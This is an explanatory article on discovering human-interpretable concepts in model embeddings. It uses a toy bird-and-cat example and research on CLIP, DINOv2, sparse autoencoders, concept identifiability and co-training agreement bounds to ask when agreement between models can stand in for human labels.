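# Finding human-interpretable concepts in model embeddings by comparing models

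## Embeddings, labels and the use of a second model

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from an input such as a picture or a sentence. A given model's lists all have the same length, so each can be treated as the coordinates of a point in the model's embedding space. Nobody decides in advance what the individual numbers stand for. The model learns how to compute them during training, which tends to place inputs that are similar in some respect close together.

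Work on this subject often uses two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images to predict which caption goes with which image. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model of the same name, which learned from 142 million images without any text. Its largest version represents each image as 1,536 numbers. Both are foundation models, meaning large models that learn from broad data and are reused for many purposes.

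The points in an embedding space are unlabelled. They can be grouped in many ways, few of which match a category that a person would recognise. The usual remedy is to have people assign every item in a dataset to a class. Labelling costs money, and the labels cover only the categories the labellers thought to include. Researchers have therefore developed methods that propose groupings from the embeddings alone and then test each one against a second model.

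Such a method proposes a candidate concept, a grouping or feature whose meaning nobody has checked yet. The word "concept" is loose. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) relates it to a grouping of similar examples, but a candidate can also be a direction in the embedding space or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

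### Twelve pictures and two models

Suppose two models, A and B, embed the same twelve pictures, six of birds and six of cats. Three pictures of each animal have a blue background, and the rest have a green one. To keep the arithmetic simple, each embedding has only two numbers.

| Pictures | Embeddings in model A | Embeddings in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Three birds on blue | (1, 3) for all three | (2, −1), (2, 0), (2, 1) |
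| Three birds on green | (1, −3) for all three | (2, −1), (2, 0), (2, 1) |
| Three cats on blue | (−1, 3) for all three | (−2, −1), (−2, 0), (−2, 1) |
| Three cats on green | (−1, −3) for all three | (−2, −1), (−2, 0), (−2, 1) |

In model A, the first number depends on the animal and the second on the background, which has the larger effect. In model B, the first number also depends on the animal, but the second depends on how much of the frame the animal fills. The background has no effect in model B, so every bird on blue has a counterpart on green at exactly the same point.

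A person could sort the pictures by animal or by background, and either sorting would make sense to anyone who saw it. They could also put the first, fourth and ninth pictures in one pile and the rest in another for no reason.

### Linear classifiers and margin

A linear classifier separates classes with a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Researchers often train one on the embeddings of a frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed, and call it a linear probe. The margin is the distance between the boundary and the nearest items. If the margin is wide, small changes in a picture's embedding will not change its predicted class.

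In model A, a vertical line through zero separates the birds from the cats with a margin of 1, and a horizontal line separates blue from green with a margin of 3. In model B, a line separates the birds from the cats with a margin of 2. No line or curve in model B can separate blue from green, because each blue picture is at the same point as a green one. Any classifier using model B's embeddings therefore gets exactly six of the twelve backgrounds right.

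### Clustering, and how to score it

The most common way to group points without labels is k-means clustering. The user picks a number of groups, k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers the total squared distance from the points to their centres. The result depends on the starting centres, so users normally run the algorithm several times and keep the grouping with the smallest total.

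For the twelve pictures with k = 2, the total in model A is 12 if the groups follow the background and 108 if they follow the animal, so k-means sorts by background. In model B, the split by animal has the smallest total, 8, so k-means sorts by animal. The algorithm works as designed in both cases, and nothing in either run shows which grouping a person had in mind.

Researchers use clustering accuracy to compare a grouping with a human labelling. They match the discovered groups one to one with the human classes in whichever way gives the most agreement, then calculate the share of items in the right class. If the human labelling is by animal, a grouping that put one cat among the birds would score 11 out of 12, or 92%. The split by background would score 50%, the lowest possible score for a two-way split.

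That 50% score shows a limit of the measure. "Blue background" is a recognisable category, yet it scores the same as a random shuffle because the benchmark's labels happened to be animals. *Universal Guideline-Driven Image Clustering via a Hybrid LLM Agent* (2026) describes newer test sets that allow for this by giving the same images several valid groupings, such as fruit by colour or by species. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, went further and argued that nobody can judge a clustering without knowing what its user wants to do with it. On that view, a human labelling is one useful reference among several, and a high score against it shows that a method recovered that particular set of categories.

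Real embeddings have the same problem as model A, though to a lesser degree. In *The Pursuit of Human Labeling*, Gadetsky and Brbić (2023) ran k-means on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, using embeddings from a model trained on the same photographs without labels. Clustering accuracy was 66.9%, while a linear classifier trained with the human labels on embeddings from the same model reached 89.5%. So the space contained flat boundaries that fit the human classes fairly well, but k-means found different ones.

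### Why a search needs a criterion

There are too many possible groupings for a person to go through them all and pick out the good ones. Labelling each of the twelve pictures 0 or 1 gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible labellings. Swapping 0 and 1 leaves the groups unchanged, so there are 2,048 distinct groupings, one of which puts every picture in a single group. That leaves 2,047 ways to split the twelve pictures in two. There are 86,526 ways to split them into three groups, and about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to split a hundred pictures into two. Hardly any of these splits mean anything to people, so a search needs a criterion that scores a split without asking a person.

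Linear separability is one such criterion. In model A, a flat boundary can reproduce only six of the 2,047 splits. Two are the splits by animal and by background, and the other four separate one combination of animal and background, such as birds on blue, from everything else. In model B, thirteen splits are linearly separable, and most of them mix animal with size in the frame.

The criterion works this well only because the two spaces are so small. In a space with d dimensions, a flat boundary can reproduce every two-way labelling of up to d + 1 points, provided the points have no special alignment. A 1,536-dimensional embedding would therefore make all 2,047 splits of twelve pictures separable, including the meaningless ones. Researchers get around this by proposing a labelling for the whole dataset, training the classifier on one part, and checking whether it gives the proposed labels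 to the rest. If the labelling were arbitrary, the classifier would get about half of the remaining items right, however perfectly it had fitted the training items. When a classifier on a model's embeddings passes this test, the model can be said to support the labelling.

Passing the test in one model is still weak evidence. Model A supports the background split, and with the wider margin.

### What a second model adds

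Of the 2,047 splits, only the split by animal is separable in both models. Model A does not represent size in the frame and model B does not represent the background, so comparing the models rules out splits that depend on either feature.

The central idea of the methods that compare models is that a split only one model supports may reflect a quirk of that model's training, while a split that several models support may reflect something in the world. Gadetsky and Brbić observe that neural networks can do well on groupings that capture accidental patterns in the data. They propose that many human labellings, by contrast, are separable in the embeddings of any good enough model. A second embedding space can therefore be used to check groupings found in the first.

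*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports such a quirk in CLIP. It averaged CLIP's predictions over images that shared a background and found that railway tracks strongly pushed the predictions toward "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the object in the picture had nothing to do with trains. This is probably because tracks and trains often appear together in CLIP's training data.

The check has to apply to each model separately, because the split should show up in both. If we instead join the two embeddings of each picture into one longer list and run k-means on that, one model can determine the result. For the twelve pictures, this gives the split by background again, with a total squared distance of 68 against 116 for the split by animal, because the large gap between blue and green in model A outweighs all the differences in model B. Joining did help on CIFAR-10, where Gadetsky and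 Brbić found a clustering accuracy of 81.4% for DINOv2 joined with their first model, against 75.5% for DINOv2 alone.

Researchers looking for the likely human labelling reject candidates that the models disagree on, such as the split by background. If they want to know how the models differ, they keep that split, because model A represents the background and model B does not. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, give an example of this second use, with one model whose space separates circles from squares and another whose space does not. Clustering each space on its own would miss the distinction, so they look for items that are close together in the first space and far apart in the second.

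Rejecting candidates is the more contestable use, because it relies on inferring that a grouping means something to people from its support in several models. The argument for this inference is that models with different training data and objectives should have different quirks, so a grouping that appears in all of them probably has a common cause outside them. A mathematical argument supports this for two classifiers whose errors are suitably independent. CLIP and DINOv2 look like a good pair on these grounds, because CLIP learned from captions and DINOv2 did not. Oquab and colleagues also point out that captions only approximate what is in an image, so the two models can be expected to retain different information. *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić, 2024) combined them to search for human labellings on 26 datasets.

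The models' agreement might still come from their training data rather than from the world itself. Both learned from photographs that came largely from the web, where trains mostly appear on tracks. If both models group pictures by the presence of tracks, their agreement reflects how photographers usually take pictures of trains.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give a broader reason to expect agreement. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they argue that neural networks with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. How far this goes is in dispute. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected the usual similarity scores for the inflation that comes with model size. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after this correction, the trend towards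 agreement largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry but survived for measures of which items are neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can produce the disappearance, and they regard global convergence as an open question. The agreement about neighbours is encouraging because it matters most for grouping pictures. Convergence also has a drawback for these methods, since a second model identical to the first would reject nothing.

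In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence on whether people can interpret the dimensions that models share. For each of 162 vision models, they broke the pattern of similarities among 22,248 photographs of objects into fifty dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a weight. They scored each dimension by how consistently a counterpart appeared in the other models. For 1,059 of the dimensions, online raters then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights and judged whether these had anything in common. The raters found 78% of the dimensions that recurred least uninterpretable, compared with 4% of those that recurred most.

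That is a large difference, and it supports using agreement as a filter. But roughly a fifth of the least shared dimensions made sense to the raters, and a method that discarded all the least shared dimensions would lose those too. The blue background in the twelve pictures would be lost in this way. The dimensions that only a few models had also contributed as much to each model's pattern of similarities as the shared ones did. The test conditions favoured agreement on human categories, since Mahner and colleagues used photographs of everyday objects and models that people had built for tasks they find useful. They suggest testing complex scenes and pictures with little human relevance next.

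## Clusters, directions and features as candidate concepts

We have to extract a candidate concept from one model before we can test it on a second. A candidate usually takes one of three forms. A cluster is a set of items whose embeddings lie close together. A direction is a vector v in the embedding space, and an item with embedding x gets the score x · v, which can take any value from low to high. A sparse autoencoder feature is also a direction, but each item scores above zero on only a few features.

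All of these can be found by approximating a matrix A of a dataset's embeddings, with one row per item, as the product of two matrices, A ≈ UVᵀ. Each column of V is a candidate concept, and each row of U holds one item's scores on the candidates. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats the common methods as ways of solving this problem with different constraints on U and V.

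| Method | Constraint on the scores, U | Constraint on the candidates, V |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | A single 1 per item, zeros elsewhere | None; each candidate ends up as a cluster's centre |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Scores on different candidates are uncorrelated | Directions are at right angles |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | No negative scores | No negative numbers |
| Sparse autoencoder | No negative scores, nearly all zeros | Directions of length 1, usually more of them than the embedding has numbers |

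Each method's constraints determine which concepts it can represent. On model A's embeddings of the twelve bird and cat pictures, k-means with four groups puts birds on blue, birds on green, cats on blue and cats on green into separate clusters, with a total squared distance of zero. None of these clusters corresponds to "bird". Because k-means puts each picture in exactly one cluster, it cannot record the animal and the background separately. PCA returns one direction for the background and one for the animal, and gives every picture a score on both.

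### Clusters of image segments and words

A photograph usually contains several things, so clustering whole photographs mixes them. ACE, a method from *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), cuts the photographs into segments first. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that uses ACE, samples 50 images of a class by default and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. It then computes each segment's embedding in one layer of the network and sorts the segments into ten clusters with k-means. Asphalt, for example, appears in nearly every photograph of a police van, so it forms a cluster. ACE also discards segments unlike the rest of their cluster, such as a patch of grass from a single photograph.

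*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) explains that the centre of each cluster then serves as a direction. To measure whether the network uses the concept, ACE moves each image's embedding slightly in that direction and calculates the share of images for which the network's score for the class goes up. Yeh and colleagues point out that a high share shows that a concept is related to the predictions, but not that the discovered concepts account for them. They describe a completeness score that tests this by comparing the accuracy achievable from the concept scores alone with the accuracy of the full network.

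ACE, like any method that clusters one model's embeddings, depends on how well distances between those embeddings reflect similarity. If a network places unrelated segments close together, they will form a cluster.

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered words by their embeddings in BERT, a language model whose embedding of a word depends on the sentence it appears in. They took 250,000 sentences from news articles and dropped function words, words that occurred once and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 word occurrences. Each occurrence started in its own cluster. They then repeatedly merged the two clusters whose merger added least to the total squared distance between embeddings and their cluster's mean, until 1,000 clusters remained. Three annotators judged 279 randomly chosen clusters from BERT's last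 layer, reading the sentences the words came from.

The annotators found a meaningful relation in 243 of the 279 clusters (87%), counting any linguistic relation, including a shared suffix. The merging also produced a hierarchy, and 142 of 187 clusters still made sense to the annotators when combined with their sibling cluster.

Only 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, with a match defined as at least 90% of a cluster's words having the same tag. Many of the others reflected distinctions that the standard tags lack. For example, decimal numbers in percentages and decimal numbers in sums of money fell into separate clusters. Another cluster grouped "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" with "moms" and "granny", and included "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff that did not mention anyone's sex. People can easily interpret this cluster, but it reflects a stereotype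 in BERT's training text. Interpretability therefore does not show that a grouping has a basis outside the model.

The merging procedure needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 occurrences. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024) used k-means instead, which handled 906,000 occurrences in 14 gigabytes. In a BERT model with extra training on part-of-speech tagging, 68.3% of the k-means clusters had the same tag for at least 95% of their words, and 75.5% of the tags had at least one matching cluster. In Llama-2-7B, a larger language model without that training, the figures were 27.5% and 55.6%. The extra training makes the embeddings group more by tag, so the Llama figures are a better guide to what clustering finds in a general-purpose model.

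### Directions from the differences between items

Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, look for concepts in the differences between items. The title refers to the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who thought of concepts as differences. Subtracting one embedding from another removes whatever the two items have in common. In model A, a bird on blue minus a bird on green gives (0, 6), which is the background direction. A bird on blue minus a cat on blue gives (2, 0), which is the animal direction. A bird on blue minus a cat on green gives (2, 6), which mixes the two. If we draw pairs at random and count opposite differences as the same, each pure difference occurs twice as often as each mixed one. Frequent differences are therefore reasonable candidates for concepts.

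The method has these steps:

1. Draw as many random pairs as there are items, using each item once on each side of the subtraction, and compute the differences.
2. Project all the embeddings onto each difference and compute the skewness of the resulting scores, which measures how lopsided their distribution is. If the skewness is negative, reverse the difference.
3. Cluster the differences with k-means, giving each one a weight inversely proportional to its skewness. Without the weights, differences on which most items score near zero and a few score very high would dominate, and many clusters would be near-duplicates.
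4. Use the cluster centres as the candidate directions.

Cornet and colleagues extracted 6,144 directions from each of several image, text and audio models. They tested the directions on 874 attributes that people had labelled, such as the style of a painting or the part of speech of a word. For each attribute, they found the single direction that predicted it best and recorded its error. Their method had the lowest error of any unsupervised method on 13 of 20 tasks. On photographs in 100 classes, using DINOv2's embeddings, its error was 0.0055, compared with 0.0096 for the best sparse autoencoder and 0.0044 for a method that used the labels.

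Much of the gain came from subtracting embeddings. In recognising names in text, k-means had an error of 0.118 when clustering the embeddings themselves and 0.067 when clustering the differences. However, the test needs the labels to choose the best direction for each attribute, and it gives no information about the thousands of other directions. Cornet and colleagues acknowledge that a meaningful direction would score badly if the labels did not cover it.

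### Sparse autoencoder features

From an embedding x, a sparse autoencoder computes a list of scores z, which is usually several times as long as x. It then builds a reconstruction x̂ by multiplying each direction in its dictionary by the corresponding score and adding up the results. Training minimises this quantity over the dataset:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute scores, multiplied by a number λ that the user chooses. A larger λ pushes more scores to zero. A common alternative drops the second term and keeps only the k largest scores for each item. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) explains that it makes sense to keep few scores nonzero because a single sentence or picture usually involves few concepts, even though the whole dataset may involve many.

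Sparse features can overlap, since a picture can activate "bird" and "blue background" at once, and they can vary in strength. But the training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features, so the features may not mean anything to people.

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are good for finding concepts that nobody had in mind, but less useful for working with concepts people can already name. On 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, they cite classifiers trained on the features doing no better than classifiers trained on the original embeddings. This is unsurprising, because the autoencoder computes its features from the embeddings and cannot add information. It does produce a list of candidate concepts without researchers having to name them first. In speeches from the US Congress, the features included criticism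 of Congress for inaction, postal reform, and people named Katie or Kathryn. Researchers can then check which features predict an outcome they care about, such as a speaker's party.

### Curved concepts

Some concepts do not fit a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week around a ring and colours on a curved surface, shapes the paper calls manifolds. A flat ring spans two directions, and the day depends on the position around the ring, so neither direction alone represents "day of the week".

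A sparse autoencoder could represent the ring compactly with a few features that are active for every day. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama's embeddings, but none did this consistently. Instead, the features covered small, overlapping stretches of each shape. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others tracked the decade. A person looking at one of these features would see only part of the concept and could easily misname it.

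Sparse autoencoders can divide a curve into features in many ways, which may partly explain why two trained on the same embeddings from different random starting points often learn different features. This also complicates comparisons between models, because two dictionaries can differ even when the underlying shapes are the same. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reassemble the shapes by grouping features that tend to be active together or that exclude each other. This recovered the shapes for colour and temperature without labels, and found one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They call the procedure a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

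Clustering can also find curved groups if it looks for dense regions of any shape. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) did this for nine language models after compressing the embeddings to 50 dimensions, and gave each word a degree of membership in each region. However, the median share of words that fell in any region was only about 45%, and the method treated the rest as noise.

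### A test of clusters against sparse features

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, tried clustering and sparse autoencoders on the same problem. They trained networks to recognise broad concepts, such as "contains vegetables", and then searched the embeddings for narrower ones, such as "contains onions". They used labels for the narrower concepts only for scoring. The score is the probability that the final model ranks a random picture with the concept above a random picture without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

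Clustering scored 0.90 on photographs of birds and the sparse autoencoder 0.85. On computer-generated pictures of kitchens, clustering scored 0.86 and the sparse autoencoder 0.88, and on two simpler datasets clustering scored 0.01 higher. One would expect sparse features to do better on kitchens, where several ingredients appear together and the clusters allow only one each. They did score higher there, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

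The result for birds is hard to attribute to clustering. The clustering method was designed to combine embeddings from networks built on different foundation models, such as CLIP and DINOv2, so the gain may come from using a second model. The two methods also used different rules for matching candidates to labels. Hill and colleagues preferred the sparse autoencoder because it needs less computation and produces fewer duplicates.

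### Whether one embedding space can determine the concepts

All of these methods return candidates for any embedding space, and they often return different ones. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, asked when a method provably returns the right ones. They assume that a known number of true components, such as an object's colour and size, generated each picture, and that the model's embedding e is a linear mixture of these components. That is, e = Dz, where z lists the components and D is an invertible matrix. A method identifies the components if it finds a matrix M for which Me always equals z, apart from the components' order and scale.

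PCA does this if the components are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie at right angles in the embedding space. Model A meets all three conditions, with variances of 1 for the animal and 9 for the background. Suppose we shrink the effect of the background until its variance is also 1. The scores along the two diagonals are then also uncorrelated, so PCA could return the diagonals instead of the true axes. One of the diagonals gives birds on blue a high score, cats on green a low score and everything else zero.

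Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for scores that are statistically independent, which is a stronger requirement. On the diagonals, a picture with a non-zero score on one must score zero on the other, so the scores are dependent and ICA rules the diagonals out. ICA works for any invertible D, but the true components must be independent and at most one can be Gaussian (bell-curve). Two Gaussian components with the same variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same from every angle, so ICA cannot recover their directions.

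Concepts in real pictures are often not independent. Suppose five of the six birds but only one of the six cats had a blue background, perhaps because people photograph birds against the sky. ICA's guarantee would no longer apply, and if the variances were equal, PCA would choose the diagonal that mixes bird with blue. Leemann and colleagues describe a real classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most of the jack-o'-lanterns in its training pictures had dark backgrounds.

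For dependent components, they replace the statistical assumption with one about how the components change the image. If each component affects its own set of pixels, as the colours of a bird's wings and legs do, disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) can search for directions that respond to separate parts of the image. A looser version, independent mechanism analysis (IMA), lets the affected pixels overlap as long as the effects are at right angles. It also requires the relative strength of the effects to vary between images, because otherwise it could not distinguish splitting the sky into left and right from splitting it into upper and lower. Both proofs also require the model to ignore changes in the image that the components do not explain.

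Leemann and colleagues tested these methods on computer-generated pictures with six known components, two of which they made correlated. They scored how closely the discovered directions matched the true components one to one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gain was 29%, from 0.497 for the original axes of one model to 0.641 with DMA. One of the new methods scored highest in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and correlated pair. In the twelfth, DMA lowered the score by 22%. In a separate test on a classifier with uncorrelated components, ICA scored 0.652 and DMA only 0.369. The best method therefore depends on whether the components are correlated, which a user without labels may not know. Leemann and colleagues also acknowledge that real photographs seldom meet DMA's or IMA's assumptions exactly.

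Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, show that linear mixing is not the only source of the difficulty. Suppose an embedding takes only two values, u and v, equally often. There could be two equally common concepts, one of which always produces u and the other v. Or one concept could occur three quarters of the time and produce u in two cases out of three, while a rarer concept always produces v. Both accounts predict the same embeddings, but v always indicates the second concept under the first account and is equally likely to come from either concept under the second. More data from the same model cannot show which account is right, so choosing between them requires a further assumption.

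A second model can replace part of that assumption if it differs from the first in a useful way. If its embeddings were an invertible linear mixture of the first model's, linear classifiers could make the same splits in both spaces, and the comparison would add nothing. Model B's embeddings don't encode the background, so a linear classifier can use them to split the pictures by animal but not along the diagonal. But correlation in the data weakens this check too. If five of the six birds and one of the six cats were on blue, a classifier that recognised only the animal would still get the background right for ten of the twelve pictures.

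## When agreement between two classifiers can replace labels

A classifier normally learns from labels that people supply. If a second classifier receives different information about the same items, its output can replace those labels. Researchers studied this idea long before CLIP and DINOv2 existed, and their results show when agreement is good evidence.

### Two networks that label each other's inputs

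People who see a cow often hear mooing at the same time. Neither signal comes with the label "cow", but each can serve as a label for the other. Virginia de Sa turned this observation into an algorithm in *Learning Classification with Unlabeled Data* (1993).

It uses two small networks, one for each sense. Each network holds a set of reference points in the space of its inputs, and each reference point has a class. To classify an input, the network finds the nearest reference point and outputs that point's class. Training goes as follows:

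1. Pick random inputs as the reference points.
2. Give the points provisional classes. For each pair of inputs that occurred together, find the nearest point in each network and strengthen the links from both points to the same output. Points that often respond together end up in the same class, whose name is arbitrary.
3. Take a pair of inputs and let each network output a class. Each network then treats the other's output as the correct label.
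4. In each network, find the two points nearest to the input. If the input lies close to the border between them and exactly one of them has the class that the other network chose, move that point towards the input and its rival away.
5. Strengthen the link from the nearest point to the class that the other network chose, so that a point can change class over time. Return to step 3.

Moving the points shifts the borders between classes. In the simplest case, each input is a single number and each network separates two classes at a threshold, b₁ for one network and b₂ for the other. The disagreement rate is the share of pairs for which the networks give different answers:

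P(x₁ < b₁ and x₂ > b₂) + P(x₁ > b₁ and x₂ < b₂)

Anyone can measure the disagreement rate without labels. De Sa's companion paper, *Minimizing Disagreement for Self-Supervised Classification*, gives conditions under which the thresholds that minimise this rate also minimise the number of mistakes. The best thresholds must misclassify the same fraction of each class, and the disagreement rate must have only one minimum apart from the trivial ones, where both networks put everything in the same class and so never disagree.

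The test used recordings of ten vowels by 75 speakers, and each recording was described by two numbers. Both networks drew on the same recordings, and whenever one received a vowel, the other received a randomly chosen recording of the same vowel. In a variation, de Sa randomly matched one network's vowels with the other's before each run, so that [a] in one network might always come with [i] in the other.

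| Method | Vowels classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Provisional classes only (step 2) | 60% |
| Clustering within each network, then the best possible labels | 72% |
| Reducing disagreement, same vowel in both networks | 76% |
| Reducing disagreement, vowels matched at random | 79% |
| A related method that trains on the true labels | 80% |

The random matching helped because it paired two vowels that sound alike with partners that sound different from each other. Each network's labels were therefore most reliable for the vowels that the other network was most likely to confuse.

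These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. They measure accuracy on the recordings used to train the networks, and a different supervised model reached 86.1% on this dataset. De Sa also had to know the vowels to build the pairs. Each input's partner was chosen at random from examples of the same vowel, so the two networks' inputs were independent once the vowel was fixed. The theory depends on this independence, which real pairs of signals seldom have.

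### What a disagreement rate can hide

Two classifiers that choose between two classes agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used this to relate agreement to accuracy. If e₁ and e₂ are the classifiers' error rates and e₁₂ is the share of items that both get wrong, the disagreement rate is

d = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂

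If half the pictures in a set show birds and half show cats, very different pairs of classifiers can have the same disagreement rate.

| Pair of classifiers | Error rate of each | Both wrong | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 10% | 1% | 18% |
| Errors fall on the same pictures | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Both always answer "bird" | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Errors are independent but very common | 90% | 81% | 18% |

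Judged by agreement alone, the classifiers with independent errors look worse than the equally accurate ones with shared errors. Two classifiers that ignore the pictures and always give the same answer look perfect. A search that only minimises disagreement would therefore settle on a useless pair of classifiers unless something else ruled it out.

The classifiers with 90% error separate birds from cats as well as those with 10% error do, but with the names swapped. Swapping every classifier's answers leaves their agreement unchanged, so agreement cannot show which group is the birds. This does little harm when the aim is to discover groups, since a person can name them afterwards. Clustering accuracy also ignores the names.

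A disagreement rate of 18% also fits a perfect classifier paired with one that is wrong 18% of the time. A third classifier resolves this. If all three make independent errors, Platanios and colleagues' equations give

(1 − 2e₁)² = (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃)

where d₁₂ is the disagreement rate between classifiers 1 and 2, and so on. If all three rates are 18%, the right-hand side is 0.64, so e₁ is either 10% or 90%. Assuming that the classifiers do better than chance leaves 10%. Nobody has looked at a label, but the independence assumption has done a lot of work.

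### The co-training bound

Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced co-training in 1998 as a way to learn from a few labelled items and many unlabelled ones. It applies when each item has two views, meaning separate sources of information about its class, such as the words on a web page and the words in links that point to it. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001) proved in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* that the disagreement between two classifiers, one for each view, limits how often they can be wrong.

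Their theorem assumes that the views are independent given the class. If x₁ and x₂ are the two views and y is the class, then P(x₁ | x₂, y) = P(x₁ | y), and the same holds with the views swapped. For example, once we know that a page belongs to a professor, the words on it must not help us predict the words in the links.

Let Dᵢ be the share of the items in classifier 2's class i that classifier 1 puts elsewhere. With enough data, classifier 1's error rate on the matching true class is at most

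Dᵢ / (1 − 2Dᵢ)

With limited data, a term for sampling error increases the top of this fraction and reduces the bottom, which must stay above zero for every class. At 18% disagreement, the bound is 0.18 / 0.64, or about 28%, although the true error rate in the example above was 10%. At 5% disagreement, the bound is 5.6%. Once disagreement reaches a third, the bound is 100% and no longer informative.

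The proof relies on the fact that the class is the only link between the views. It has three steps:

1. If the classifiers agree on more than half of the items in classifier 2's class i, there must be some true class for which classifier 1 outputs i more than half the time. No true class can have two such outputs, so outputs and true classes match one to one.
2. Among the items that classifier 2 puts in class i, some truly belong to the matching class and some do not. On those that do not, classifier 1 outputs i less than half the time, so they add more disagreement than agreement. The share that truly belongs must therefore be at least the agreement minus the disagreement, which is 1 − 2Dᵢ.
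3. On the items that truly belong, classifier 1 errs at its usual rate for that class, because independence means that classifier 2's answer makes no difference. These errors are all disagreements. So (1 − 2Dᵢ) times the error rate is at most Dᵢ, and dividing gives the bound.

The theorem covers each misleading case in the table. Classifiers that always answer "bird" put no items in the "cat" class, so the sampling error for that class is unbounded and the condition fails. The theorem guarantees accuracy only up to a renaming of the classes, and Dasgupta and colleagues suggest using a few labelled items to find the right names. The independence assumption excludes classifiers that share errors.

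The twelve bird and cat pictures satisfy the assumption. Model A's embeddings vary with the background, and model B's vary with how much of the frame the animal fills. Among the birds, each background occurs once with each size, and the same is true of the cats. So for either animal, knowing the background doesn't help predict the size, or vice versa.

### From agreement to human categories

The theorem concerns a class y that links two views. The claim that agreement between models reveals categories that people use is broader, and it rests on two premises:

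1. Every good embedding space supports the categories that people use.
2. Not every good embedding space supports a grouping that people do not use.

Premise 2 alone implies that a grouping supported by all good spaces is a human category. Premise 1 ensures that a search for human categories does not discard them.

Premise 1 is false if it covers all human categories. People can easily tell blue backgrounds from green ones, but model B cannot separate them. Real models can lose such categories too. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, notes that models trained without labels emphasise invariance to augmentations, which are altered copies of the training pictures. If the alterations change the colours, training encourages the model to ignore colour, and a grouping by colour may be hard to find in its embeddings. Gadetsky and Brbić's weaker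 claim, that strong models support many human labellings, is more plausible. Under that claim, a method can find some human categories, but a grouping it rejects may still be meaningful.

Premise 2 is harder to defend, and the co-training bound supports it less than it may seem to. The bound shows that two classifiers with low disagreement must both follow y. The proof assumes that y accounts for everything the views have in common, but it doesn't require y to be a category that anyone uses. For two models trained on web photographs, y could be the presence of railway tracks rather than trains.

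The models could also share more than one thing. Suppose we replace model B with a second model that represents both the animal and the background, as model A does. Two classifiers could then both detect the background and never disagree, while getting half of the animals wrong. The bound would not apply to animals, because the two embeddings would still be related through the background even once we know the animal. A person might recognise "blue background" as a concept, but the classifiers could also agree on a shared pattern that no one would recognise, such as an image compression artefact.

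So premise 2 depends on the models having different quirks. *Ranking and combining multiple predictions without labeled data* (2013) gives examples of classifiers that might be close to independent, such as advisers who have not communicated, or algorithms with different design principles or independent sources of information. CLIP and DINOv2 fit this description only in part, because their training data overlap and they receive the same picture at test time. A blurred picture or an odd camera angle may therefore mislead both, whereas the networks in the vowel experiment received different recordings.

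### Whether models make independent errors

Agreement rates alone cannot determine how accurate classifiers are. For three classifiers, Platanios and colleagues count four agreement rates that we can measure without labels and seven unknown error rates, including the rates at which two or three classifiers err together, so infinitely many combinations of error rates can fit the same agreement rates. They choose the combination in which the errors are least dependent, and on two real datasets this gave estimates within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. But this choice would still give wrong estimates for classifiers whose errors are strongly dependent.

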